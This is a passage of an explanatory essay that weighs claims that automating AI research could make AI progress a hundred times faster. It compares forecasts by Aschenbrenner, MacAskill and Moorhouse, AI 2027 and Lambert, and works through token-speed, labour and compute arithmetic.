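# Could AI Research Run a Hundred Times Faster? The Claim, Its Conditions and What It Would Mean for the Arrival of Transformative AI

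## What would it mean for AI research to go a hundred times faster?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable, or making systems with a given ability cheaper to train and run. A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do most of the leading work, each with a large staff and a very large stock of specialised chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside these companies, and ask whether handing over the rest of the work could squeeze years of advances into months. Several forecasters estimate that the thinking part of the work could run about a hundred times faster once AI systems do it instead of people.

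"A hundred times faster" can describe how quickly one AI system thinks, how much research work gets done, or how quickly AI improves. A system that thinks a hundred times faster would not necessarily make AI improve a hundred times faster. The effect depends on how companies make AI progress now.

### Hardware and software

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the sources of AI progress into computing power, or "compute", and software. Researchers can often get a better system by training a similar design with more compute. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Companies get more compute by spending more on chips, or because chip designers deliver more computing power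 for the same money. Everything else that improves AI counts as software, including the structure of the model, the training algorithm, the choice and cleaning of data, and the "scaffolding" of tools and helper programs around a finished model.

According to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of about 3.3 times a year for chips overall.

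Software progress is harder to measure. The usual method is to ask how much less training compute a given level of ability takes than it did a year earlier. If better software cuts the requirement to a third, the same chips do the work of three times as many, and researchers combine the two sides in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from software

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that software multiplies effective compute about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The interval is wide because companies often keep their training compute secret and because tests of ability stop being useful within a few years. Older estimates, which covered only pretraining (the first phase of training, in which a language model learns from a large amount of text), were closer to threefold.

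Software progress is less separate from hardware growth than the formula suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the period's key innovations at small scale and found that these accounted for less than a factor of ten. From the literature, they estimated that other innovations add less than another factor of ten. Much of the rest appears only in large training runs. In their experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 calculations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. They extrapolate this result to runs about 100,000 times larger than their largest experiments, so the size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain. If the effect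 holds there, some of what looks like software progress has depended on hardware growth and would slow if the hardware stopped growing.

Claims about a hundredfold speed-up concern software because improvements there take effect sooner than improvements in hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the main delay in software at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Factories need many months to produce better chip designs in quantity, and new chip factories take years to build.

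### One turn of the research cycle

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, describe a typical month at a leading company. A team has an idea, codes it and tries it in a miniature run, mainly to catch bugs. The better ideas go into a small training run. Each team does about one of these a week. The most promising ideas then get larger runs, and a few changes end up in the big run that produces the next model. The chips are seldom idle, because one team's experiments run while another team writes code or analyzes its results.

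Some of these steps are conceptual research, which involves reading, reasoning, deriving results and choosing among ideas. Others are empirical research, which involves training and testing models and so uses computing hardware.

| Step | Kind of research | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Find an idea and decide that it deserves a test | Conceptual | Thinking |
| Write the code and debug it in a miniature run | Empirical | Mostly labour, a little compute |
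| Train at small scale | Empirical | Compute |
| Work out what the result means and what to try next | Conceptual | Thinking and discussion |
| Train at larger scale to see whether the gain survives | Empirical | Compute |
| Build the change into the main training run | Empirical | Compute, for months |

The second row is hard to classify because writing experiment code belongs to empirical research but is labour, which an AI system can speed up as it can speed up reasoning. An AI system that coded instantly would shorten the empirical steps, but they would still depend just as much on chips. Forecasters therefore often divide the work differently. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong, separates coding from "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Research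 taste covers much of conceptual research, but it depends on experimental results.

Sources disagree about how much of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, which matters a good deal for what follows. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, the big training run takes most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI put only 10% of its R&D compute into final training runs and 90% into experiments, including all training that did not directly shape a released model. Similar estimates exist for Chinese companies. The estimate deserves more weight than the sketch, and it suggests that research companies use their chips mainly to test ideas rather than to build the product.

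### Three meanings of a hundredfold

Serial speed is how fast one running copy of an AI system, an "instance", works through a line of thought compared with one person. Research labour is the total thinking that people and AI systems put into research. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. Simple arithmetic for an imaginary company with 1,000 researchers shows that any one of these can be 100 while the other two are far lower.

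If the company had a single AI instance that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person, that instance would do the work of 100 people. Research labour would rise by a tenth, from the equivalent of 1,000 people to 1,100, and progress would barely speed up.

If it gains 99,000 AI instances that think at human speed, its research labour rises a hundredfold. This is probably the easiest of the three to reach. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. But a proof that takes one person a month, with each step depending on the one before, would still take about a month, and experiments would still have to wait for chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that thirty times as many researchers, with no more compute, would speed up progress about threefold,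 with a range from 1.5 to 6.

For the last case, suppose the 1,000 people keep their old speed and hours, but every experiment they choose advances AI a hundred times as much as before. The progress multiplier is then about 100. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this logic when they argue that choosing experiments N times as valuable multiplies progress N times, whatever happens to the other steps. The estimated differences between existing researchers are much smaller. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which better choice of experiments accounted for 3.25. A hundredfold gain from choice alone would need judgment far beyond that of the best people in the field. Kokotajlo and Lifland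 think this is possible, but nobody has observed it.

Real forecasts mix the three. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine AI researchers as good as the company's best, thirty times as fast and thirty times as numerous as its human staff. That would supply 900 times as many hours of human-equivalent work (30 × 30), which they estimate would make software progress 25 times faster. For AI systems that only code, they suppose coding goes about a hundred times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster, because the team must still wait for runs, discuss results and choose the next experiment. These figures come from small informal surveys and from judgment. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later, in large part because it now expected smaller speed-ups before that point.

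### What the progress multiplier counts

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing two versions of the same company, one that uses AI systems to speed up its research and one that may not. Neither may add more than a small amount of compute. If the company without AI needs five weeks to make the software progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5.

The speedup in overall progress is measured in calendar weeks, which include time spent waiting for experiments to finish. The "thirty times faster" in the same forecast excludes that waiting, because it describes only how quickly an AI system completes its own tasks. Confusing the two figures would overstate the effect on progress. If progress ran a hundred times faster, AI would have to advance as far during one three-month training run of the present kind as it would have in 25 years at the old pace. A multiplier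 that high therefore requires shorter training runs or ways to improve a model without a new run.

The company without AI is hypothetical, so nobody can observe the multiplier directly. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's version, that company still hires at the historical rate and may use AI systems as raw material, for example to generate training data, as long as they do not help to improve the research itself. Other forecasters compare with the past instead. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defined an acceleration as a two-year period in which a typical year's progress from 2018 to 2024 happens every four months. It measured progress in effective compute, which includes hardware as well as software, so a surge in chip spending could produce a threefold acceleration with no help from AI.

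The gap between software and the whole of AI progress also changes the headline number. Effective compute is hardware multiplied by software, so their growth rates, taken on a logarithmic scale, add. Suppose that each supplies half of progress, which is roughly Kokotajlo and Lifland's view, and that software progress goes a hundred times faster while hardware keeps its old pace. Then:

overall speed-up = (½ × 100) + (½ × 1) = 50.5

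Making software progress a hundred times faster thus makes overall progress about fifty times faster, and a hundredfold overall speed-up would require software progress to go 199 times faster. This is an illustration, not a finding from any source, but it does not depend much on the even split. If chips grow 3.3 times a year and software grows tenfold, Epoch AI's best guess, software supplies about two-thirds of progress and the overall speed-up is about 66. The ends of Epoch AI's interval give 37 and 77. All of these figures assume that software gains do not need growing hardware, an assumption that the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues put in doubt.

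Kokotajlo and Lifland make the same conversion in reverse, doubling an estimate of the overall speedup to get one for software alone. The estimate comes from an earlier survey that asked five current or former staff of leading AI companies how fast AI would progress overall if each employee had thirty AI copies working thirty times as fast. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and centred on about 5.

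### Full automation, takeoff and transformative AI

Full automation of AI R&D is the point at which AI systems can do every task that an AI company's researchers and engineers now do. Forethought means systems that could replace any remote R&D worker at a leading company. The AI Futures Project treats an AI system that replaces the whole coding staff as an earlier milestone, since people would still choose the experiments. The definition concerns ability, and as Cunningham and colleagues note, a company could keep employing human researchers after AI had become able to replace them, because of regulation or slow adoption.

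Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasters define its start and end differently. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson measured takeoff from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expected that to take about three years, with clearly superhuman AI within a year after. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure from a superhuman coder to AI far better than the best human at every mental task, and their median is about one year. Because the two forecasts cover different stretches, they differ by less than "three years" and "one year" suggest.

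Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up those changes to the same degree. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" abilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. They show that narrow abilities could accelerate without broad ones, for instance if data for other kinds of work were scarce.

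The size of the speed-up matters to forecasters because it determines how long the remaining research will take. Ten years of progress at the old pace would take five years at an overall multiplier of 2 and about ten weeks at 50. A forecaster who assumed a multiplier of 100 when the true figure was 5 would expect that progress to be complete nearly two years too early, and the opposite mistake would make the forecast nearly two years too late.

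## Who has claimed a hundredfold speed-up, and what exactly did they claim?

The idea that machines could speed up their own improvement is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" but gave no multiplier. Modern forecasters do put numbers on what would follow, and their forecasts require only an AI system that can do AI research, a job people already do entirely on computers, rather than one that beats people at everything.

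### Aschenbrenner's hundred million researchers

The boldest numbers came from Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Decade Ahead*, a series of essays he published in June of that year, after leaving OpenAI. He makes the argument in the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, on his site Situational Awareness. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches human experts at mental work, and superintelligence means AI that is vastly better at it than they are.

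Aschenbrenner began by estimating how many automated AI researchers the chips of 2027 could run. He assumed tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100 and worked out their output from 2024 prices. An hour on an A100 cost about a dollar, and a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Thirty million chips would therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He guessed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match roughly 170 million people thinking day and night. He rounded this up to 200 million and set aside half the chips for experiments, which left the equivalent of 100 million people.

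The count assumes that a far more capable model will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did, and that a token of machine thought is worth as much as a token of human thought. Either assumption could be badly wrong. But his conclusion that research labour would grow enormously would hold even if the count were a hundred times too high, because that would still leave a million AI researchers, and by his estimate the leading companies then had a few hundred people each on this work.

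Aschenbrenner's hundredfold figure refers to thinking speed. He supposed that each copy would start at about five times human speed. He then used an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that an operator can give up k³ copies of a model in exchange for one copy that runs k² times faster. If k is 5, 125 copies can be exchanged for one that runs 25 times faster, or 125 times human speed. Aschenbrenner estimated that this would give about a million researchers working at around a hundred times human speed.

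By his own figures, there would be fewer copies. If the chips do the work of 100 million people and each copy thinks five times as fast as a person, there are 20 million copies, and trading copies for speed leaves 160,000. Together these do the work of 20 million people, so the extra speed reduces the total labour by four-fifths. Aschenbrenner expected better software to make up this loss quickly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released only a year after the original GPT-4, reasoned about as well and ran about ten times faster. He therefore predicted 100 million researchers, each at a hundred times human speed, not long after automation began.

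### From a hundredfold to tenfold

Aschenbrenner's figure for the pace of progress was much smaller. He argued that automated researchers could make ten years of algorithmic gains in one year or less, a speed-up of at least tenfold. Better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three (half an order of magnitude) each year, so ten years of gains would cut it by a factor of about 100,000.

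In Aschenbrenner's account, a hundredfold gain in serial speed, on top of an enormous increase in the number of automated researchers, makes algorithms improve about ten times faster. He called it conservative to expect a tenfold gain from a million times more research effort, but he also wrote that a million times more effort would not bring a million times more progress. Taken literally, a tenfold gain from a millionfold increase implies that each tenfold increase in effort raises the pace by less than 50%. He credited algorithms with about half of the growth in effective compute, so if hardware kept its old pace, AI as a whole would improve only about 5.5 times faster (½ × 10 + ½ × 1).

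The gap is due to experiment compute. A hundred million AI researchers would have no more chips for their experiments than the people they replaced, and Aschenbrenner thought this the most important obstacle. Still, he found it hard to believe that they could not use the same chips ten times as well. Much research happens at small scale. The first transformer, for example, needed only eight chips for a few days. He expected that as clusters grew, models the size of GPT-4 would count as small scale, and a company could train 100,000 of them in a year. AI researchers could also spend the equivalent of months checking their code before a run, and learn to predict results without running the experiment. Any efficiency gains they found would free chips for more experiments.

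Most of this is conjecture. The closest thing to evidence is that colleagues at AI companies agreed, when Aschenbrenner asked them, that avoiding bugs and poorly chosen experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Only the top of that range matches his tenfold figure, so if the saving were smaller, other advantages would have to supply the rest.

Aschenbrenner also reported a counterargument from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why the many thousands of machine-learning researchers at universities contribute so little to the leading models if more research effort speeds up progress so much. Bradbury's answer was that they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that few academics worked on language models, that those who did lacked the companies' unpublished knowledge, and that none of them could think at a hundred times human speed. These are reasonable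 explanations of why academics are a poor test, but Bradbury's question remains a good one because they do not show that extra thinkers would help without extra chips.

Aschenbrenner expected the other obstacles to matter less. He thought the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which could delay full automation by a couple of years. He saw no reason to expect algorithmic gains to reach their limit within the next five orders of magnitude. Ideas do get harder to find, but he estimated that algorithms had become about a hundred times more efficient in four years while the research effort at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. On those figures, a million times more effort would be far more than progress requires. But this comparison attributes all the gains to researchers, when their supply of chips was also growing. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips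 would not have that help.

### How his dates look now

In the faster version of Aschenbrenner's forecast, AGI would arrive in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. In a slower version, AI engineers with blind spots would make the work 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026–27. Systems able to automate more than 90% of research would make it at least three times faster in 2027–28, and the tenfold pace would follow in 2028–29.

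As of October 2026, only the first of these stages has come due. The AI systems that now write most of the leading companies' code resemble the flawed engineer he described, but their use does not show that research as a whole runs 1.5 times faster. The later stages could still arrive on time, but if they slipped by three to five years, as the AI Futures Project's forecast for automated coding has, the tenfold pace would come between 2031 and 2034.

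He assumed that software progress was threefold a year, but Epoch AI's best guess is now tenfold. At that rate, human researchers alone would make five orders of magnitude of progress in five years, and fitting that into one year would take only a fivefold acceleration. The two rates are not quite comparable, because he counted improvements made after a model's main training separately.

### Labour that multiplies every year

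MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue from growth rates instead of a count of chips, and they consider technology in general. They measure "AI research effort" by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. By their figures, companies' stock of chips for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year. For example, reaching the same score on a broad knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and about $0.04 less than three years later. Together, these trends would support an AI "population" that grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

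From this they conclude that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human effort. The 600 is a ratio of growth rates, 2,400% a year divided by 4%, and the "100x faster" in their cautious scenario is likewise 400% divided by 4%. Neither figure means that an AI system thinks a hundred times faster than a person or that discoveries arrive a hundred times sooner.

This growth matters little until AI systems approach what MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity, when those systems together can do almost all of the thinking that human researchers do. They expect parity within two decades and perhaps much sooner. In their cautious scenario for the ten years after parity, training runs stop growing, AI does not accelerate its own software, and the other trends slow. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. The aggressive scenario keeps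 growth at 25-fold a year and reaches a hundred-trillion-fold increase.

They then ask how much research effort it would take to make a century of technological progress in ten years. Their model, drawn from the economics of growth, assumes that each advance makes the next one harder to find and that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. In the model, total effort must rise about 600-fold over the decade to make progress ten times faster. The cautious scenario's ten-million-fold increase in effort would bring more than three hundred years of progress in the decade, an average speed-up of at least thirty times. As in Aschenbrenner's account, labour has to grow by far more than the pace of progress does.

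The most obvious objection is that science needs laboratories, materials and time, and more thinking does not make a drug trial go faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that extra thinking becomes less and less useful when equipment stays fixed. They reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slower fields. They add that with so much labour available, it would be worth devoting millions of years of thought to designing the most informative experiments. To allow for the remaining slowdown, they require 10,000 times more effort instead of about 1,000, and the cautious scenario exceeds that by a factor of a thousand.

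The argument depends on this allowance, which is a judgment. It treats a shortage of experiments as a fixed loss that enough thinking can make up for. If thinking and experiments can replace each other only up to a point, a further thousandfold increase in thinking beyond that point would add almost nothing. The reply about averages also depends on how much a century of progress in mathematics can count for if medicine makes none.

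The 25-fold rate has another weakness. Prices fall tenfold a year only for abilities that models already have, so before parity developers get more copies of systems that cannot do the whole job. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that developers can use the same gains to run fewer, smarter systems, and they expect this to raise research effort even faster. They also concede that tests of AI ability use tidy, self-contained problems, whereas researchers must choose directions, coordinate with other teams and wait days for results. This concession matters more for the date of parity than for what would follow it.

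### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Forecasters who model only AI research often assume a size for the AI workforce instead of calculating it from the number of chips. In their 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software on fixed hardware, Davidson and Houlden assume that each human researcher has 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900 (30 × 30), though neither the speed nor the number of copies reaches a hundred.

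Davidson and Houlden assume these numbers as a starting point. The number of copies looks modest next to other estimates. Forethought argues that soon after full automation, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are human researchers today, and Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million would mean hundreds of thousands of AI researchers for each human researcher at a leading company.

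By the earlier estimates for such a workforce, 900 times as much labour would make overall progress only about 5 times faster, or software progress about 25 times faster.

### Lambert's objection

The forecasts above predict a hundredfold increase in speed or labour but a much smaller acceleration in progress itself. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the progress multiplier itself passes a hundred, and AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence within months. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, objected to this forecast in *State of play of AI progress* (2025), published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He describes it as a move from twice the present speed to a hundred times within a few years, with the time for experiments included, and calls this "very unlikely".

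Lambert argues that research could accelerate so much only if computing efficiency and the difficulty of writing code were all that held it back. AI coders help with both. In his experience, progress depends more on studying data, building intuitions and launching "yolo runs", training runs that a researcher starts on a hunch. While building the Tülu 3 language models, for example, his team found that a small set of synthetic examples of following instructions also made the models better at mathematics and reasoning. The team had no test score to guide them to this discovery, which he calls lucky.

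He also distrusts the steep rise in test scores that makes an explosion look close. Companies treat popular tests as training goals, he writes, and pay up to millions of dollars for new data that closely resemble the questions. A score that goes from near zero to near perfect in a year may mean only that a company decided to work on that test. He also doubts that companies short of compute would give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of chips. If research led to explosive progress, he argues, companies would give serving customers a far lower priority than they do.

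Lambert and Aschenbrenner agree that intuition about experiments is very valuable, but disagree about whether AI can acquire it. Aschenbrenner quotes the AI researcher Jason Wei, who calls people able to get a big run right on the first attempt "10-100x AI researchers". Aschenbrenner expects that a system trained to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments would surpass the best people. Lambert expects that training on narrow scores will produce systems that are good at raising narrow scores. Neither had tested this, and the answer largely determines whether the multiplier is large or small.

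Part of Lambert's argument is out of date. He pointed to the puzzle that AI systems with nearly all human knowledge had made no discoveries of their own, and AI systems have since produced original mathematical proofs. But a computer can check a proof, and his doubts concern research where no such simple check can tell good results from bad ones. Lambert gives no multiplier, but he expects AI to make research easier and faster without an obvious acceleration, which would rule out Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up as well as the hundredfold one.

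### The claims side by side

Vladimir Nesov, in comments on the forum LessWrong, argues that language models able to do research on their own would work ten to a hundred times faster than people and speed up later discoveries by a similar factor. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the decisive ideas may need few experiments, so a shortage of chips would matter less.

| Author and date | Quantity multiplied | Size | Conditions | Conclusion about progress |
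|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Ability to design machines | No figure | A machine surpasses every person at all mental work | An "intelligence explosion" of unstated speed |
| Aschenbrenner (June 2024) | Serial speed and research labour | 100 times the speed; about a million times the labour | AI can do a researcher's whole job; tens of millions of chips | Algorithms improve at least 10 times faster |
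| MacAskill and Moorhouse (March 2025) | Research labour in all fields | Ten-million-fold or more in the decade after parity | AI matches human researchers; growth in chips and efficiency continues, perhaps more slowly | A century of technology in a decade, or 10 times faster |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Research labour | 900 times (30 copies × 30 times the speed) | Assumed from the start | Starting point for a model of software progress |
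| *AI 2027* (2025) | Progress multiplier | From 2 to 100 and beyond | Each generation of AI speeds up work on the next | Superhuman coding to superintelligence within months |
| Lambert (2025) | Progress multiplier | Rejects 100 | Progress depends on data work, intuition and compute | Steady progress without an obvious acceleration |
| Nesov (forum comments) | Serial speed | 10 to 100 times | Models do research unaided, without long searches for each answer | Later discoveries arrive sooner by a similar factor |
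| Byrnes | None; the need for experiments shrinks | No multiplier | Decisive ideas need few experiments | A shortage of chips slows progress less |

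## Can an AI researcher think a hundred times faster than a person, and what is that worth?

Aschenbrenner and Nesov both expect AI researchers to think up to a hundred times faster than people. Today's language models reason by writing a long string of tokens, many of which the user never sees, and reading them back as they go. A model's thinking speed therefore depends on how many tokens it writes per second and how many it needs for work that would take a person a day.

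### One token at a time

To write a token, a model sends the text so far through its layers, of which a large model has about a hundred. Each layer works on the output of the one before it, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. More chips let a company run more lines of thought at once, but the model must still write the tokens within each line in order.

Comparing clock speeds greatly overstates how fast an AI thinks. Synapses in the brain typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, while the clock in a graphics processor (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, ticks about a billion times a second, which would make the machine at least ten million times faster. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post from when the H100 was Nvidia's newest AI chip, explains that one tick is far too short for any useful step. Nvidia's older A100 chip needs about 4.5 microseconds,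 or thousands of ticks, for even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network. To keep most of the chip busy, a multiplication has to be large enough to take about 100 microseconds. A model with a hundred layers and two multiplications per layer, one after another, then needs 20 milliseconds for each token, so it writes 50 tokens a second.

Commercial services have since gone well past that. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, could write up to 750 tokens a second. That was up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. The older estimate of 50 assumed that the operator wants to keep the chip busy. The same calculation with 4.5-microsecond multiplications gives about 1,100 tokens a second, but leaves most of the chip's capacity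 unused.

OpenAI's fast version is the same model running on unusual hardware made by Cerebras. Cerebras (2026) explains that a GPU system keeps the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) in separate memory chips, so they must cross to the processor again for every token. Splitting the model over more GPUs adds a delay whenever the chips exchange results, and beyond some point extra chips make a single answer slower. Cerebras turns a whole silicon wafer into one processor and stores the weights beside its 900,000 cores.

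GPUs have become faster too. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that OpenAI's newer flagship runs at up to eight times the standard speed and that OpenAI's own models helped tune the software. The highest independently measured speed is for an open model, Kimi K2.6. According to Digital Today, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured it at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, 23 times the speed of the median service.

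### How many tokens make a day's thought?

Any comparison between a model's speed and a person's needs an assumption about how many tokens a person thinks per minute, because nobody can count them. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts from an estimate that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about eight a second. Aschenbrenner's guess of 100 tokens a minute gives only 48,000 a day. Both figures count a model's token as equal to a human one.

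The alternative is to give a model a task that takes a person a known time and count the tokens the model writes. Chan and colleagues use 500,000 tokens for a working day, based on a set of AI research tasks. Epoch AI uses software tasks from METR, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour working day.

The choice matters more than the chip. Dividing a model's tokens per second by the human rate that each assumption implies gives these speed-ups:

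| Tokens in a person's eight-hour day | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up at 54 tokens a second | Speed-up at 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | Guess at human thinking speed | 32 | 450 |
| 240,000 | Human thought at 380 words a minute | 6.5 | 90 |
| 500,000 | Models' output on AI research tasks | 3 | 43 |
| 800,000 | GPT-5 on software tasks, low end | 2 | 27 |
| 8 million | GPT-5 on software tasks, high end | 0.2 | 2.7 |

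At 240,000 tokens a day, a model needs 83 tokens a second to think ten times faster than a person and 833 to think a hundred times faster. At 500,000 tokens a day, it needs about 174 and 1,740 tokens a second respectively. Today's fastest services therefore reach ten times human speed on every assumption except the last, but they reach a hundred times only if a model's token is worth nearly as much as a person's, or more.

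The lower rows deserve more weight because they count what models write while doing comparable work. They may still overstate the speed of the first AI system that can match an expert. The discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a precedent from chess. In 1997, programs on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more thinking time to match the best people, and IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to match Garry Kasparov at tournament speed. An AI researcher could likewise reach expert quality first by thinking for a very long time. The rows may understate the speed of newer models, though, if those models need fewer tokens than GPT-5 did.

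An AI system also works nights and weekends. A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so an instance works 4.2 times as many hours as a person. A model that thinks 24 times faster than a person therefore gets through a hundred times as much in a week. Under the 500,000-token assumption, a model running at 750 tokens a second gets through more than a hundred times as much.

These figures cover only the time spent writing tokens. Cerebras reports that the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times faster than the standard version, and difficult exam questions 6.9 times faster. If it wrote 14 times faster throughout, about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks went to work that faster writing does not shorten, such as running a program. Even if the model wrote instantly, it would then finish those tasks less than nine times faster.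 The average writing speedup may have been below 14, which would make that share smaller, and the figures come from a company that sells fast inference.

AI research involves much longer waits. OpenAI describes researchers who start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and it expects the fast mode to allow several rounds in a working day. Faster token generation shortens the experiments only if they consist largely of running the model.

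### Speed or copies

A company that makes a model think faster gets fewer tokens from each chip. Once a GPU has loaded a layer's weights, it can apply them to many requests at once, so operators process requests in batches. A larger batch yields more tokens per chip, but each request takes longer. According to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please*, the leading companies now sell fast, priority, standard and batch versions of the same model.

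Prices give a rough idea of the exchange rate between copies and speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes running the same model at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. According to the independent guide claudefa.st's *Fast mode*, these faster tokens cost six times the standard price in February 2026 and have cost twice the standard price since May. By Steinhardt's rule for trading copies against speed, a copy that runs 2.5 times faster would replace about four ordinary copies (2.5^1.5), and each token would cost about 1.6 times as much (√2.5). The current price is close to that, while the February price was nearly four times what the rule implies. Prices also reflect demand and profit, so neither is a clean test of the rule.

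How much further speed could rise is unclear. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips calculated that circuits built for a single model could run it about a million times faster than the brain, with roughly 2,400 times as much hardware as a copy of GPT-4 then used. The post's writer called this speculative and pointed out that signals need time to cross so much silicon. The engineer expected the physical world to limit research at much lower speeds.

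### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. OpenAI's chips for running models can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens for each researcher's day, that is the work of 20 million people. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Epoch AI, whose method they follow, had arrived at 7 million in 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

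In these estimates, a "researcher" means the amount of work one person does in eight hours. An instance that writes 54 tokens per second around the clock produces about 4.7 million tokens a day, which is more than nine eight-hour days of a person's work. Twenty million researchers would therefore be about 2 million instances.

The estimate assumes today's running costs, and it also assumes that an expert's day of work takes only as many tokens as models wrote in research runs of up to eight hours. If expert work took a hundred times as many tokens, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000. Epoch AI also reports a method that divides a company's computing power by a rough estimate of the brain's, which gives only about 100,000 workers. Even that is about ten times the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at about 10,000.

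All these workers need chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips and used 44% of them, some 480,000, to run models. That capacity already serves customers, so a company that wants millions of AI researchers has to take chips from its customers, its training runs or its experiments.

A smaller workforce could need a small share of an AI company's chips or all of them. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers gives each of them 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, as Davidson and Houlden assume. The copies do the work of 900,000 people. At Epoch AI's median estimate, one chip supports about 15 workers, so the company needs about 60,000 chips, or some 6% of OpenAI's 2025 total. At the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, it needs about 1.1 million chips, roughly as many as OpenAI had. Thirty times human speed is also well above the standard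 speed of current models, and by Steinhardt's rule the extra speed would double or triple the number of chips needed in either case.

### When ten thousand copies count as a hundred

Two researchers working at the same time achieve less than twice as much as one if they try the same idea or if one has to wait for the other's result. Economists often model this loss, called the parallelisation penalty, with a power law in which N researchers working in parallel count as N^λ, where λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher count as 100 researchers, the square root of 10,000. If λ is 0.7 they count as about 630, and if it is 0.3, only about 16.

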